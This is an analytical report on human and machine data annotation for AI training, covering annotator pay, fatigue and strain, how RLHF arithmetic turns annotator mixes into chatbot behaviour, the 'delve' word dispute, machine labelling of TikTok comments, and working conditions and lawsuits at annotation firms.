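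So pay can change how much people do, and it can improve quality where extra effort leads to a better answer. But a dollar for a few minutes' proofreading is very different from a wage that somebody depends on to buy insulin, and none of these experiments shows whether fair pay changes judgements of offence or harm.

### Fatigue and distress

In a hate speech labelling study in Beck's thesis, annotators were less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive the more tweets they had already labelled. The effect was significant but small. Tiredness could explain it, and so could habituation, since a mild insult may seem harmless after many worse ones.

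The changes can look much larger over longer periods. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students, all native Setswana speakers, who labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh.

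The researchers recorded the time of every label, which let them check several explanations:

- **Speed:** The students got faster, from a median of about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 seconds. But most of the increase came early, while agreement was still high.
- **Difficulty:** Agreement was about the same for short and long tweets, and for tweets that a language detector found hard to identify as Setswana.
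- **Working on autopilot:** Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9.
- **Delay:** When all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, kappa was 0.98. When more than a day separated the first label from the last, it was 0.65.

The runs are weaker evidence of inattention than they seem. Shuffling the finished dataset's positive, negative and neutral labels into random order would still produce an average run length of about 1.6. A student who had started to use one label more often would also produce longer runs without being less attentive.

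The delays are also hard to interpret. The students finished the early batches close together and the last one over several weeks, when tests and coursework were due, so delay, fatigue and pressure from university all increased together. It isn't obvious why a gap of a day should change how anyone reads a tweet. Students working at the same time might have talked to each other, although the researchers describe their labelling as independent. If they conferred at first and later stopped, agreement would have fallen without anyone getting tired. Randomly assigning tweets to early and late sessions, with the students working apart, would separate some of these explanations.

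Distress is a more serious possibility, but there is less evidence on it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under lasting strain may come to prefer chatbot answers that comfort the user immediately and postpone practical advice. If many annotators work under the same strain, their preferences would shift in the same direction, so collecting more labels wouldn't cancel the shift.

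Their arithmetic is simple. Suppose annotators in an ordinary state prefer the comforting answer half the time, and strain raises this by 15 percentage points. If 20% of the labels come from people under strain, the comforting answer wins

0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53

or 53% of comparisons. The figure is the same with a thousand labels or a million.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make clear that the numbers in their paper are invented. The paper offers a hypothesis, predictions and a plan for testing them, but no data on annotators. Most of the evidence they cite for psychological strain comes from content moderation and labelling harmful material, and they acknowledge that little is known about people who compare chatbot answers.

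Their planned pilot would test the proposed measures of comforting language on three versions of one open model, using its responses to 200 prompts, some of them about grief or loneliness. It can't show what strain does to a human annotator, because the new preference labels used to train those versions came from another model, GPT-4o. Their most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for comforting answers grows with their exposure to disturbing material. Testing it would require records that only companies hold.

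*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) considers mood and fatigue when choosing who should label an item, but its annotators are simulated, and the program makes them more tired after a set number of labels. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) examines limits on viewing time in image classification, not judgements of harm. Small changes over the course of a task are fairly well supported, but none of these studies tested whether distress alters preference data.

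### The missing experiment

Kern and colleagues tested how a difference in screen design affected models trained on the labels, and Parmar and colleagues did something similar with the examples in labelling instructions. Neither study varied pay, the threat of rejection or exposure to disturbing material, the conditions that Miceli and other labour researchers consider most important. Ho and colleagues varied pay and the threat of rejection, but they used tasks with known correct answers and didn't train a model on the labels.

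An experiment that combined these approaches would randomly assign annotators to realistic working conditions for several weeks. One group could have a guaranteed hourly wage, and another could be paid per item and lose pay for answers that differed from the majority. Everyone would label the same comments and compare the same chatbot answers under the same guidelines. The researchers would keep each person's labels, train a model on each group's data, and test all the models on new items labelled by people from every group.

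Researchers should run at least one condition twice, with different annotators each time. The differences between the two datasets, and between the models trained on them, would show how much variation to expect from a change of annotators alone. The study of the five screens lacks this comparison.

Because it would be unethical to distress people just to see how their labels change, researchers could study people who already do distressing labelling work. They could randomly vary the order of assignments, so that some people compare chatbot answers before a batch of violent material and others afterwards. They could also randomly choose which teams are first to get improvements such as longer breaks, counselling or guaranteed pay.

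## Whether annotators' judgements shape chatbots

A change in annotators' labels matters to a chatbot's users only if training on those labels changes how the chatbot behaves. Most chatbots begin as language models that predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then train them on example answers, and after that on preference data. This last stage usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because of the arithmetic RLHF uses, a change in who is recruited as an annotator could by itself reverse what a chatbot learns.

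### From comparisons to behaviour

RLHF has three main steps:

1. Annotators compare answers to the same question and record which is better.
2. Developers train a second program, called a reward model, to give any answer a score. Training adjusts the scores until they make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

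If answer A has the score rA and answer B has the score rB, the usual formula in step 2 is

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the same comparisons.

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of a business plan. In answer A, the chatbot says bluntly that the plan will lose money, and in answer B, it praises the idea before mentioning the risk. One group of annotators prefers A 80% of the time, and another prefers it 20% of the time. If the first group makes 70% of the comparisons and the second makes the rest, A wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of all comparisons.

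| Share of comparisons from the first group | A wins | A's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 70% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 38% | −0.49 |

Nobody changes their mind between the second row and the last, but the reward model now favours B. An ordinary reward model has no information about who compared the answers, so it has to score each answer the same for both groups. When the groups are evenly mixed, it treats the two answers as equally good, although each group has a clear favourite.

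The last step can exaggerate a majority. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving far from its earlier behaviour. Suppose it starts out giving only answers A and B, equally often. In theory, training settles at odds of e^(lead/β) in favour of A, where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, a lead of 0.49 makes the chatbot give A 62% of the time, which matches the annotators. With β = 0.1, it gives A more than 99% of the time, even though annotators favoured B in 38% of comparisons.

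### Whose judgements earlier chatbots matched

This arithmetic assumes that annotators report their own preferences. But when OpenAI's researchers built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, they wanted annotators whose judgements matched their own. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how they compared applicants' answers with their own and counted it against anyone who agreed less than 75% of the time. They also graded applicants' replies to sensitive questions. Once the work began, they settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They wrote in their paper that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

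A filter like this makes an annotator's background matter less. If the researchers preferred blunt answers, they would mostly admit people from the first group in the example, whichever country they recruited in. But the filter is loose, since an applicant could disagree with the researchers on a quarter of the test and still pass.

A chatbot's judgements can also resemble those of people who never worked on it. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers from 87 countries to judge 600 items, half about whether an action is socially acceptable and half about hate speech. The volunteers weren't paid, but could see how their answers compared with other people's and with an AI system's. The researchers averaged each group's ratings for every item, then correlated the averages with existing dataset labels and with the answers of models including GPT-4, OpenAI's best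 at the time.

These are some of the results for GPT-4 on social acceptability, grouped by where people had lived longest. "Confucian" is the study's name for a group of East Asian countries.

| Group | Ratings | Agreement within the group (alpha) | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
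| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Latin American | 281 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| African Islamic | 316 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models mainly match Western, white, college-educated and younger people. The Confucian result doesn't fit that summary well, and the low figures at the bottom are hard to interpret because the African Islamic group supplied only about one rating per item, compared with about 28 from the English-speaking group. The African Islamic raters also agreed with each other very little. By a rough calculation, even a model that matched their shared view perfectly would correlate with their recorded ratings at only about 0.5. GPT-4 may have been further from their view than from an American's, but these figures are not enough to establish that.

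A correlation also cannot show where a resemblance came from. GPT-4 could have learned what English speakers find acceptable from the text it was first trained on, before any annotator compared its answers.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied preferences between chatbots directly. In late 2023 they paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models about subjects they chose, including controversial ones. Each person used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" to rate up to four models' answers to their opening message. The models are long out of date, but the study's findings about the people are still useful.

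The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this is chance, because even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings. People had also chosen their own topics, and one model that did well in conversations about controversies did badly in ordinary ones.

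Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 Americans, picked the model each group rated highest, and measured how much other people liked it. Small groups more often chose a model that was worse for the population. When only men chose, everyone else tended to be worse off. Groups of 100 white people chose better for the population on average than representative groups of 100 did, but worse for people who weren't white.

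No model could please most people. If participants were offered the most popular model alongside three others, they would choose it about 45% of the time, compared with 25% if they picked at random. A developer might respond by training a chatbot to adapt to each user, and *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the same participants' profiles and ratings to experiment with this.

The simulation is about choosing among finished models, which differ in many ways that annotators don't control. None of these studies trained copies of one model on different groups' comparisons, so they can't show how recruiting different annotators affects training.

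### The dispute over "delve"

One well-known claim about annotators' influence concerns the word "delve", which spread quickly through scientific writing after ChatGPT appeared. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern wrote in The Guardian that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and proposed that African annotators had passed their usage on to the chatbot.

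Juzek and Ward looked for "delve" in a collection of texts from many varieties of English and found no sign that it was especially common in any of them. This is weak evidence, because the collection has only about a million words for most varieties, and all forms of "delve" together occur about four times per million words in news text. With so few uses to count, a variety that used the word twice as often as others might not stand out.

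*AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) used a much larger collection of online news. "Delve into" was most frequent in several Asian countries, including Malaysia and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. Use of the phrase nearly tripled in 2023, so the country figures may include some chatbot-written text. News also differs from business correspondence. Still, this is the best evidence on the point, and it goes against Hern, though it doesn't rule out an influence from annotators in Asia.

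Ugwuanyi thinks people blamed "delve" on Africans because they already regarded African English as odd. "Delve" ranked only ninth on one list of ChatGPT's favourite words, behind "explore" and "tapestry". The suspicion also harms people who write this way. When the investor Paul Graham called the word a sign of ChatGPT, Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and that foreign professors already suspected them of cheating.

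Whatever its origin, "delve" could have spread through preference data if annotators liked answers that contained it. Juzek and Ward tested this with 201 people in India, who chose between pairs of abstracts. When one version had "delve" in its first sentence, participants preferred the other about 58% of the time. The word was notorious by then, so they may have taken it as a sign of AI writing. Annotators in 2022 would have had no reason to do so.

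A year later, the same researchers avoided that problem by leaving out "delve" and 20 other notorious words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after preference training, and listed the words that the later version used more. They then recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts with similar content but different numbers of the listed words. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

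Even a preference this small could matter. It corresponds to a lead of about 0.10. With the light penalty in the earlier example (β = 0.1), the chatbot would use the wordier style about 72% of the time.

The preference itself is less certain. Juzek and Ward call the result highly significant, but their main test treats 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from only 213 people (another 187 were excluded for failing checks on attention, speed or completion). A further analysis allows for repeated ratings, but it tests whether the share differs from zero rather than from 50%. The share's standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a result 2.4 points above an even split could easily be chance. The study also had no participants from Britain or America, so it couldn't show that Africans like these words more than anyone else.

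Favourite words may also come from an earlier stage of training. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked open models for one-word answers and compared versions saved at successive stages. One model, asked 200 times to pick a word, never chose "serendipity" before it was trained on example answers. After that training, it chose "serendipity" 14% of the time, more often than any other word, and preference training then reduced this to 2%. Only 395 of the 2.15 million examples contained the word. "Delve" may have a different history, but the result shows that a chatbot can acquire a habit of using a word without annotators preferring it in comparisons.

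The idea that chatbots overuse "delve" because their annotators were African therefore has little support. More plausibly, as Juzek and Ward also suggest, annotators skimming unfamiliar text in a hurry take impressive words as a sign of quality. If so, the cause would be the pace of the work, and hiring annotators in another country wouldn't change it.

### Three roles for an annotator

Even if developers knew exactly how recruitment affects a chatbot, they would still have to decide whom to recruit. Coyne argues that they must first know what an annotator's answer is for. He distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to judge, giving evidence, and exercising authority. Evidence can be about facts or about what a community thinks, and each kind requires different annotators.

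| Role | What an answer counts as | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | A guess at what the designers would say | People who reproduce the designers' judgements | As a mistake |
| Evidence about facts | Testimony about what is true | People with relevant knowledge | As a sign that somebody is wrong |
| Evidence about a community | A report of what its members think | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As part of the finding |
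| Authority | Something like a vote | A random, representative sample of the population | As a conflict to settle by a fair rule |

In the business plan example, the right choice of annotators depends on what the designers want. Designers who want a blunt chatbot should recruit from the first group and remove annotators who keep choosing B. To learn whether the plan would lose money, they need accountants, whose taste in manners is irrelevant. If they want to know what users like, the mix of annotators should match the users. If the public is to decide how frank chatbots should be, the designers need a random sample and have to accept its decision even when they dislike it.

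Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. He classifies an early Anthropic project as evidence, because its researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement. He classifies the jury software described earlier as authority. That seems generous, since the website's owner chooses the jurors, and Coyne himself says annotators gain authority only if their selection is random or representative.

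Developers often mix the roles in ways that defeat the purpose. If a company recruits a representative sample and then removes everyone who disagrees with its staff, the sample is no longer representative. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but this didn't settle whether they should apply the client's view or their own, a question Röttger and colleagues raised about datasets. A company can also say its annotators speak for the public while its staff keep control, which lets it blame a harmful answer on people who never had the power to decide.

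Coyne proposes collecting separate data for separate questions. He would let designers settle a chatbot's tone, ask people with relevant knowledge about the dose of a medicine, and consult the community about offensive words in song lyrics. He would give the public authority over politically disputed questions, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American election, though he accepts that there is a fact about who won.

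The authority role is the hardest to put into practice. People in nearly every country use the same few chatbots, and a random sample of Americans has no obvious right to decide what a chatbot tells a Kenyan. A random sample of the world would give Kenyans less than 1% of the votes. Coyne says annotators should represent the population but doesn't settle which population.

### Answers that may not be preferences

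Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no view to report, although all of these roles except extension assume that they do. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the same person may answer differently a few months later. People also form opinions on the spot, from whatever the wording brings to mind. In either case, a reward model may learn from the wording or from chance.

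The researchers searched the PRISM data for people who had contradicted themselves and found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same answer to the same message at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100. After reading the cases, the researchers judged that 25 reflected no real opinion, 14 an opinion formed on the spot, four a misunderstanding or careless reading, and one a real but unsettled view.

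These examples are less of a problem for RLHF than they seem. PRISM's participants rated several answers side by side, so a greeting could score 10 next to better answers and 100 next to worse ones. Reward models learn from the differences between answers' scores, and a person's scores can all rise or fall together without changing which answer they prefer.

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 annotators rated how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half also gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so annotators without real opinions may make dangerous requests look safer.

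But the researchers measured inconsistency across different requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They compared how widely each annotator's ratings varied within a theme with how widely random selections of that person's ratings varied. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about recognising self-harm in a friend and 95 to a request for methods makes a sensible distinction, but it raises her inconsistency score. Someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm looks consistent. The filter could therefore remove some of the most careful annotators, which might also explain why those who remain give higher ratings.

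The size of the effect is uncertain too. In an appendix, the researchers simulate verdicts by five annotators at a time. Drawing the five only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Majorities of five also change by chance when opinion is nearly even, and the appendix doesn't report what happens with two random halves. The 13.2 points are the gap between the halves, so removing one half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

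Empty answers distort a chatbot more when they lean in one direction. Suppose that in the business-plan example, with its 62% majority for A, 30% of the comparisons came from people with no opinion. If they choose at random, A's share falls to 0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 58.4%, and its lead shrinks from 0.49 to 0.34. The reward model still scores A higher, and more comparisons would make that clearer. If they choose whichever answer is longer, and so pick B 80% of the time, A's share falls to 49.4% and B moves narrowly ahead. As with annotators under strain, more data of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

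Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether filtering annotators produces a better reward model. Like Fleisig and colleagues, they recommend repeating some items. For preference data, that would mean showing an annotator the same two answers again some weeks later, in the opposite order. An annotator who chooses the answer on the left both times has probably not expressed a preference for either.

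## Whether the question survives when models do the labelling

When a client repeats an item, it has to pay people to answer the same question again. A language model can label a comment for about a tenth of a cent, and it usually produces the same label if the comment is repeated. If models take over most labelling, who the annotators are and what they earn may soon be of only historical interest.

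### The case that annotation is becoming history

Models already label text and compare chatbot answers, work that clients used to give to people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, for instance, planned to take their new preference labels from GPT-4o. Some training needs no labels at all. A model can learn programming by trial and error because a computer can check the code. According to 凤凰网, this made programming an exception at a time when chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable.

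The end of Amazon Mechanical Turk seems to fit this story. Amazon stopped accepting new clients in July 2026, announced the closure in late August, and shut the site permanently on 30 September. In a banner on the site, Amazon said only that it had made the decision "following an assessment". Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) cover payments and refunds but not the reason for the closure.

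Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser with Turkopticon, gives a more ordinary explanation in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). She says Amazon put less into the site as rivals arrived, and many workers moved to them. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific all recruit people to train models, so Amazon may simply have lost to competitors that also sell human work.

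Kauffman, another Turkopticon organiser, replied that Amazon had built a business on exploited workers and then abandoned them with a month's notice. She started the work in 2015, when illness forced her to earn money from home, and it became her full-time job. She writes that only a fraction of workers saw the banner, and that most of those she met heard the news from one another. "Their labor is still needed," she insists. The growth of Mercor and similar firms supports this, but those firms may not need the same people.

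By 2023, some workers on Mechanical Turk were using language models to do their tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 people on the site a dollar per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words. They trained a program to tell ChatGPT's summaries from summaries that people had written for an earlier study. It estimated that 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) were more likely than not to have come from a model, and gave 15 of them (33%) a probability of at least 98%. The researchers also recorded keystrokes, and the program classed as human all five summaries that involved no pasting.

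Allowing for chance, the true share on this task could be anywhere from about 20% to 61%. The Next Web presents the estimate as a fact about Mechanical Turk's workers in general, which goes too far. The researchers chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for chatbots. An annotator who only has to click "offensive" or "not offensive" would often lose time by asking a chatbot.

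A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific and again estimated that about a third of people had used a model. In a second experiment, they directly asked some people not to use one and showed them the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text. The estimate was 16% for this group and 28% for people given neither the request nor the image. Summaries that the program attributed to a model kept more of the essential keywords (40% against 31%) but were also more alike.

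Similar answers of decent quality are a problem for anyone who relies on agreement between annotators to judge their reliability. If three annotators paste the same comment into the same chatbot, they will probably agree, and Dawid and Skene's method will rate them as reliable, even though the client has paid three people for one chatbot's answer.

### Comments about immigrants on TikTok

A client can also openly pay for a model's labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (April 2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues compared human and model labelling on comments from German political parties' TikTok accounts. They used a model to pick out 25,974 comments about immigration. Six people from Prolific labelled 5,000 of these as hostile to immigrants or not, for $416. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 for $28.

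At least three people had labelled each of 1,200 comments, and the researchers treated the majority vote on each as the ground truth. They then trained four small language models on different sets of labels. The table gives the average F1 score across the two categories.

| Small model | 3,800 human labels ($316) | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels ($4) | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 74.0 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
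| ModernGBERT | 72.6 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| gbert-base | 73.5 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| xlm-r-base | 72.5 | 72.4 | 75.2 |

With equal numbers of labels, GPT-5.2 did about as well as people or better. With all its labels, it beat them on three of the four models at roughly a tenth of the cost. The comparison is slightly unfair to people because only one person labelled each training comment, though using three would have tripled the cost. Machine labelling also means that fewer people have to spend their days reading xenophobic comments, which labour researchers should welcome.

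The result depended on how the researchers asked the question. In a pilot with a single question, their human annotators reached a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.175. The researchers therefore split the question in two, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. GPT-5.2 also benefited from this change, marking 30.2% of comments as hostile with a single question and 21.8% with two.

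By a rough correction, GPT-5.2 still flags more comments than people would, 21.8% of the full collection compared with about 17%. Hakimi and colleagues point out that 21.8% is close to the 21.7% that people marked in the test set, but the researchers had deliberately oversampled comments that GPT-5.2 considered hostile under the single question. These made up about 40% of the test set, instead of 30%.

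Both models in the study, GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5, differed most from people on comments about border control, which they flagged more often by 45 to 63 percentage points, depending on the version. Classifiers trained on machine labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels were over 90% confident in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. A website that sends a moderator only the cases its classifier is unsure about would therefore miss more errors if the classifier had been trained on machine labels.

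All these scores compare machine labels with those of six people. All six lived in Germany, most were white, and the researchers hadn't screened them for political views. They agreed only moderately with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 to 0.49. An expert who relabelled 120 comments agreed with their majority label on 88% of them. That is reassuring, but six other people might have drawn a different line between criticising a policy and attacking a group, and GPT-5.2 would then have had a different score for the same labels.

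### Twelve ways of asking a model

Kern and colleagues had shown that people's labels change with the layout of the screen. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (September 2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues ran a similar test on seven language models, using the same 3,000 tweets. They asked about offensive language and hate speech separately, or together in either order. They sent tweets singly or six at a time, and either asked for a confidence score or didn't. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each of the 12 resulting designs, all of which a sensible researcher might use.

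The same model's labels agreed with a median kappa of 0.91 when nothing changed between runs, and 0.76 when the design changed. Agreement with the human majority was lower still, at 0.54. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design.

A client can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the models reacted differently. Sending six tweets at once raised the share of tweets labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. The client also can't predict the models' reactions from people's. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people marked as offensive by about six percentage points, but raised the share that the models marked by nearly three.

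Across the designs without confidence scores, the share of tweets that models marked as hate speech had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points. For people, across Kern's five screens, it was 2.7 points. This doesn't show that models are twice as sensitive as people, because the designs differed and Kern's screens had no equivalent of putting six tweets in one request. Some of the seven models were also small or old. Reiter and colleagues didn't train classifiers on the labels, so they can't tell how much of the variation would carry over to one. In the human experiment, the scores of the trained models changed less than the labels did.

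### Instructions, scoring guides and tests

Somebody has to write the instructions that a model follows. Hakimi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 their guidelines for human annotators, word for word. A model will probably flag the comment about the clowns on the council if a client's instructions define any insult to a group as offensive, but probably not if they exempt mockery of politicians. Human annotators might have questioned or forgotten the exemption, whereas a model can apply it to a million comments overnight.

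Specialists write scoring guides for work that no program can check, and annotators or models use them to mark a chatbot's answers. Suppose one consultant's guide for the business plan example gives three points for opening with the main risk and one for encouragement. The blunt answer A then scores 3 and the gentle answer B scores 1. If a second consultant reverses the points, B wins by the same margin. In preference data, each consultant would have cast one vote among thousands, but a consultant who writes a scoring guide applies their taste to every answer it covers. According to 凤凰网, firms pay other people to review the guides, which may remove some of these quirks.

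The same feature describes other jobs in this chain. Some annotators write ideal answers, or explain each step of their reasoning in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud. Others write "stumpers", requests that a model can't fulfil. Some teams invent companies. One team had to supply the documents of a fictional mining company that was considering a move into data centres, so that a second team could set problems for a model in that setting. One person recalled working on such material for 16 hours a day.

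People also choose which abilities to test. According to Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, 29 sets of test tasks cover 208 of 923 American occupations. Five questions on a single part of a job are enough for the occupation to count as covered. The sets cover 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners, so a developer who relies on them will learn much more about a model's ability in programming than in nursing. Mercor sells tests, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the unevenness is plausible and resembles that of ImageNet, which includes 118 breeds of dog.

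### Doctors, lawyers and scriptwriters as annotators

Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier find these specialists for the developers. Rates can reach $150 an hour or more, bianet reports, but many people take the work because they can't find any other. Futurism describes a woman with a doctorate from an Ivy League university who was living with her sister and receiving food stamps when she applied for a $55-an-hour job through Mercor. It also describes a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor and joked that she was training AI to take her own job.

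The most detailed account of their conditions comes from Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers for The Verge. Katya, the writer mentioned earlier, had worked for two days when Mercor paused her first project and then cancelled it. A later project was almost identical but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to make the model fail in the same amount of time. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose and pay fell as projects went on. Longreads features the screenwriter Ruth Fowler, whom four platforms hired and dismissed on seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor told her it tries to give "as much notice as possible" when projects change.

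Mercor's annotators install software that records what they do on their computers. Chris, a television writer, saw colleagues disappear from a project after they admitted to exceeding the time limit. He began switching the software off and working unpaid to look faster. Contracts also forbid annotators to name the client, even to colleagues on the same project.

In one case, this pressure clearly changed the data. A retail specialist was writing requests that a model couldn't handle. After her time limit fell from eight hours per task to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make the requests harder, then asked another chatbot to make the text sound human. Clients were paying for human expertise but got a test that chatbots had helped to write. The firms ban this and say they need the monitoring software to record hours and catch workers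 who do it. Her admission alone doesn't show how common the practice is, and the ban gives other workers who do it a reason not to admit it.

Several lawsuits concern whether these annotators are really independent contractors, as the firms classify them, or employees with rights to a minimum wage and overtime:

- **Scale AI:** A former worker sued in December 2024. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports his claim that the firm promised $25 to $40 an hour and then let software reduce people's pay. The firm later settled for $12.5 million, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a law firm's account.
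- **Surge AI:** A similar claim reached a California court in May 2025, as described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025).
- **Mercor:** A suit from May 2026 alleges that the firm misclassified more than 30,000 people, according to Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*. A month later Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration, as reported by Morse (2026), in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*.

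These are allegations, and a settlement doesn't prove them. Arbitration is usually private, so if Mercor succeeds, outsiders may learn little about how it treats people.

Mercor's own figures are hard to interpret. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), a statement by its chief executive, announces a valuation of $20 billion and refers to more than five million experts in its network "getting paid". Earlier in the year the firm put its weekly workforce at about 30,000, or 0.6% of that number, so most of the five million have presumably registered without working regularly. Business is certainly growing, though. *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, in The Information, reports that the firm plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and hopes to attract Chinese developers as clients.

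### Work that still pays cents

Low-paid annotation also continues, but nobody seems to have counted the people who do it. The news agency AFP interviewed some of them for Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia, worked for five platforms and earned 5 to 25 cents per task. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan, outlined wounds in photographs of dead people and says he had no mental health support. He is vice-president of an association of about 800 annotators in Nairobi.

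Scale AI owns both high-paying and low-paying platforms. Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for specialists, while AFP reported that Remotasks paid about one cent for some tasks that could take hours. Scale AI replied that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. If Scale AI is right, either the one-cent tasks were exceptions or AFP had the time or the price wrong.

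AFP cites a forecast that the labelling market will grow from $3.8 billion in 2024 to more than $17 billion within five years. We can't infer from this how many low-paid annotators there will be, because $400 buys either one hour of a lawyer's time or between 1,600 and 8,000 of Fuentes's tasks. Spending could multiply while the number of people labelling for cents falls. The sociologist Antonio Casilli interviewed annotators from 30 countries and found that most live in low-wage countries, but his interviews don't show whether their number is rising.

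### Which of the older arguments still apply

A model doesn't depend on labelling for income, so it won't change a label for fear of a rejection, as a human annotator might. The labour researchers' argument about dependence therefore doesn't apply to models, though it does apply to the specialists, with some differences. A lawyer who can earn $400 an hour elsewhere can turn down a bad contract, but Chris had no other income, and the monitoring and the threat of removal affected him much as the threat of a ban affected the Venezuelans.

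Perspectivists lose most when a client switches to a model, because keeping every annotator's label is of little use when one model has labelled everything. Three runs that agree with a kappa of 0.91 are closer to three answers from the same person than to a consensus. The model's tendencies affect the whole dataset, as one strict person's would on a team of three. Adding a second model helps only where its tendencies differ from the first's, and in the TikTok study both models flagged too many comments about border control.

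The historians' questions about who chose the categories, and how they worded the question, still apply almost unchanged when models do the labelling. The answers may even be easier to find, because a client can publish a model's exact instructions, which was never possible for a conversation between annotators and their team leader. Other researchers can also rerun the instructions with different wording, as long as the developer still offers the same model.

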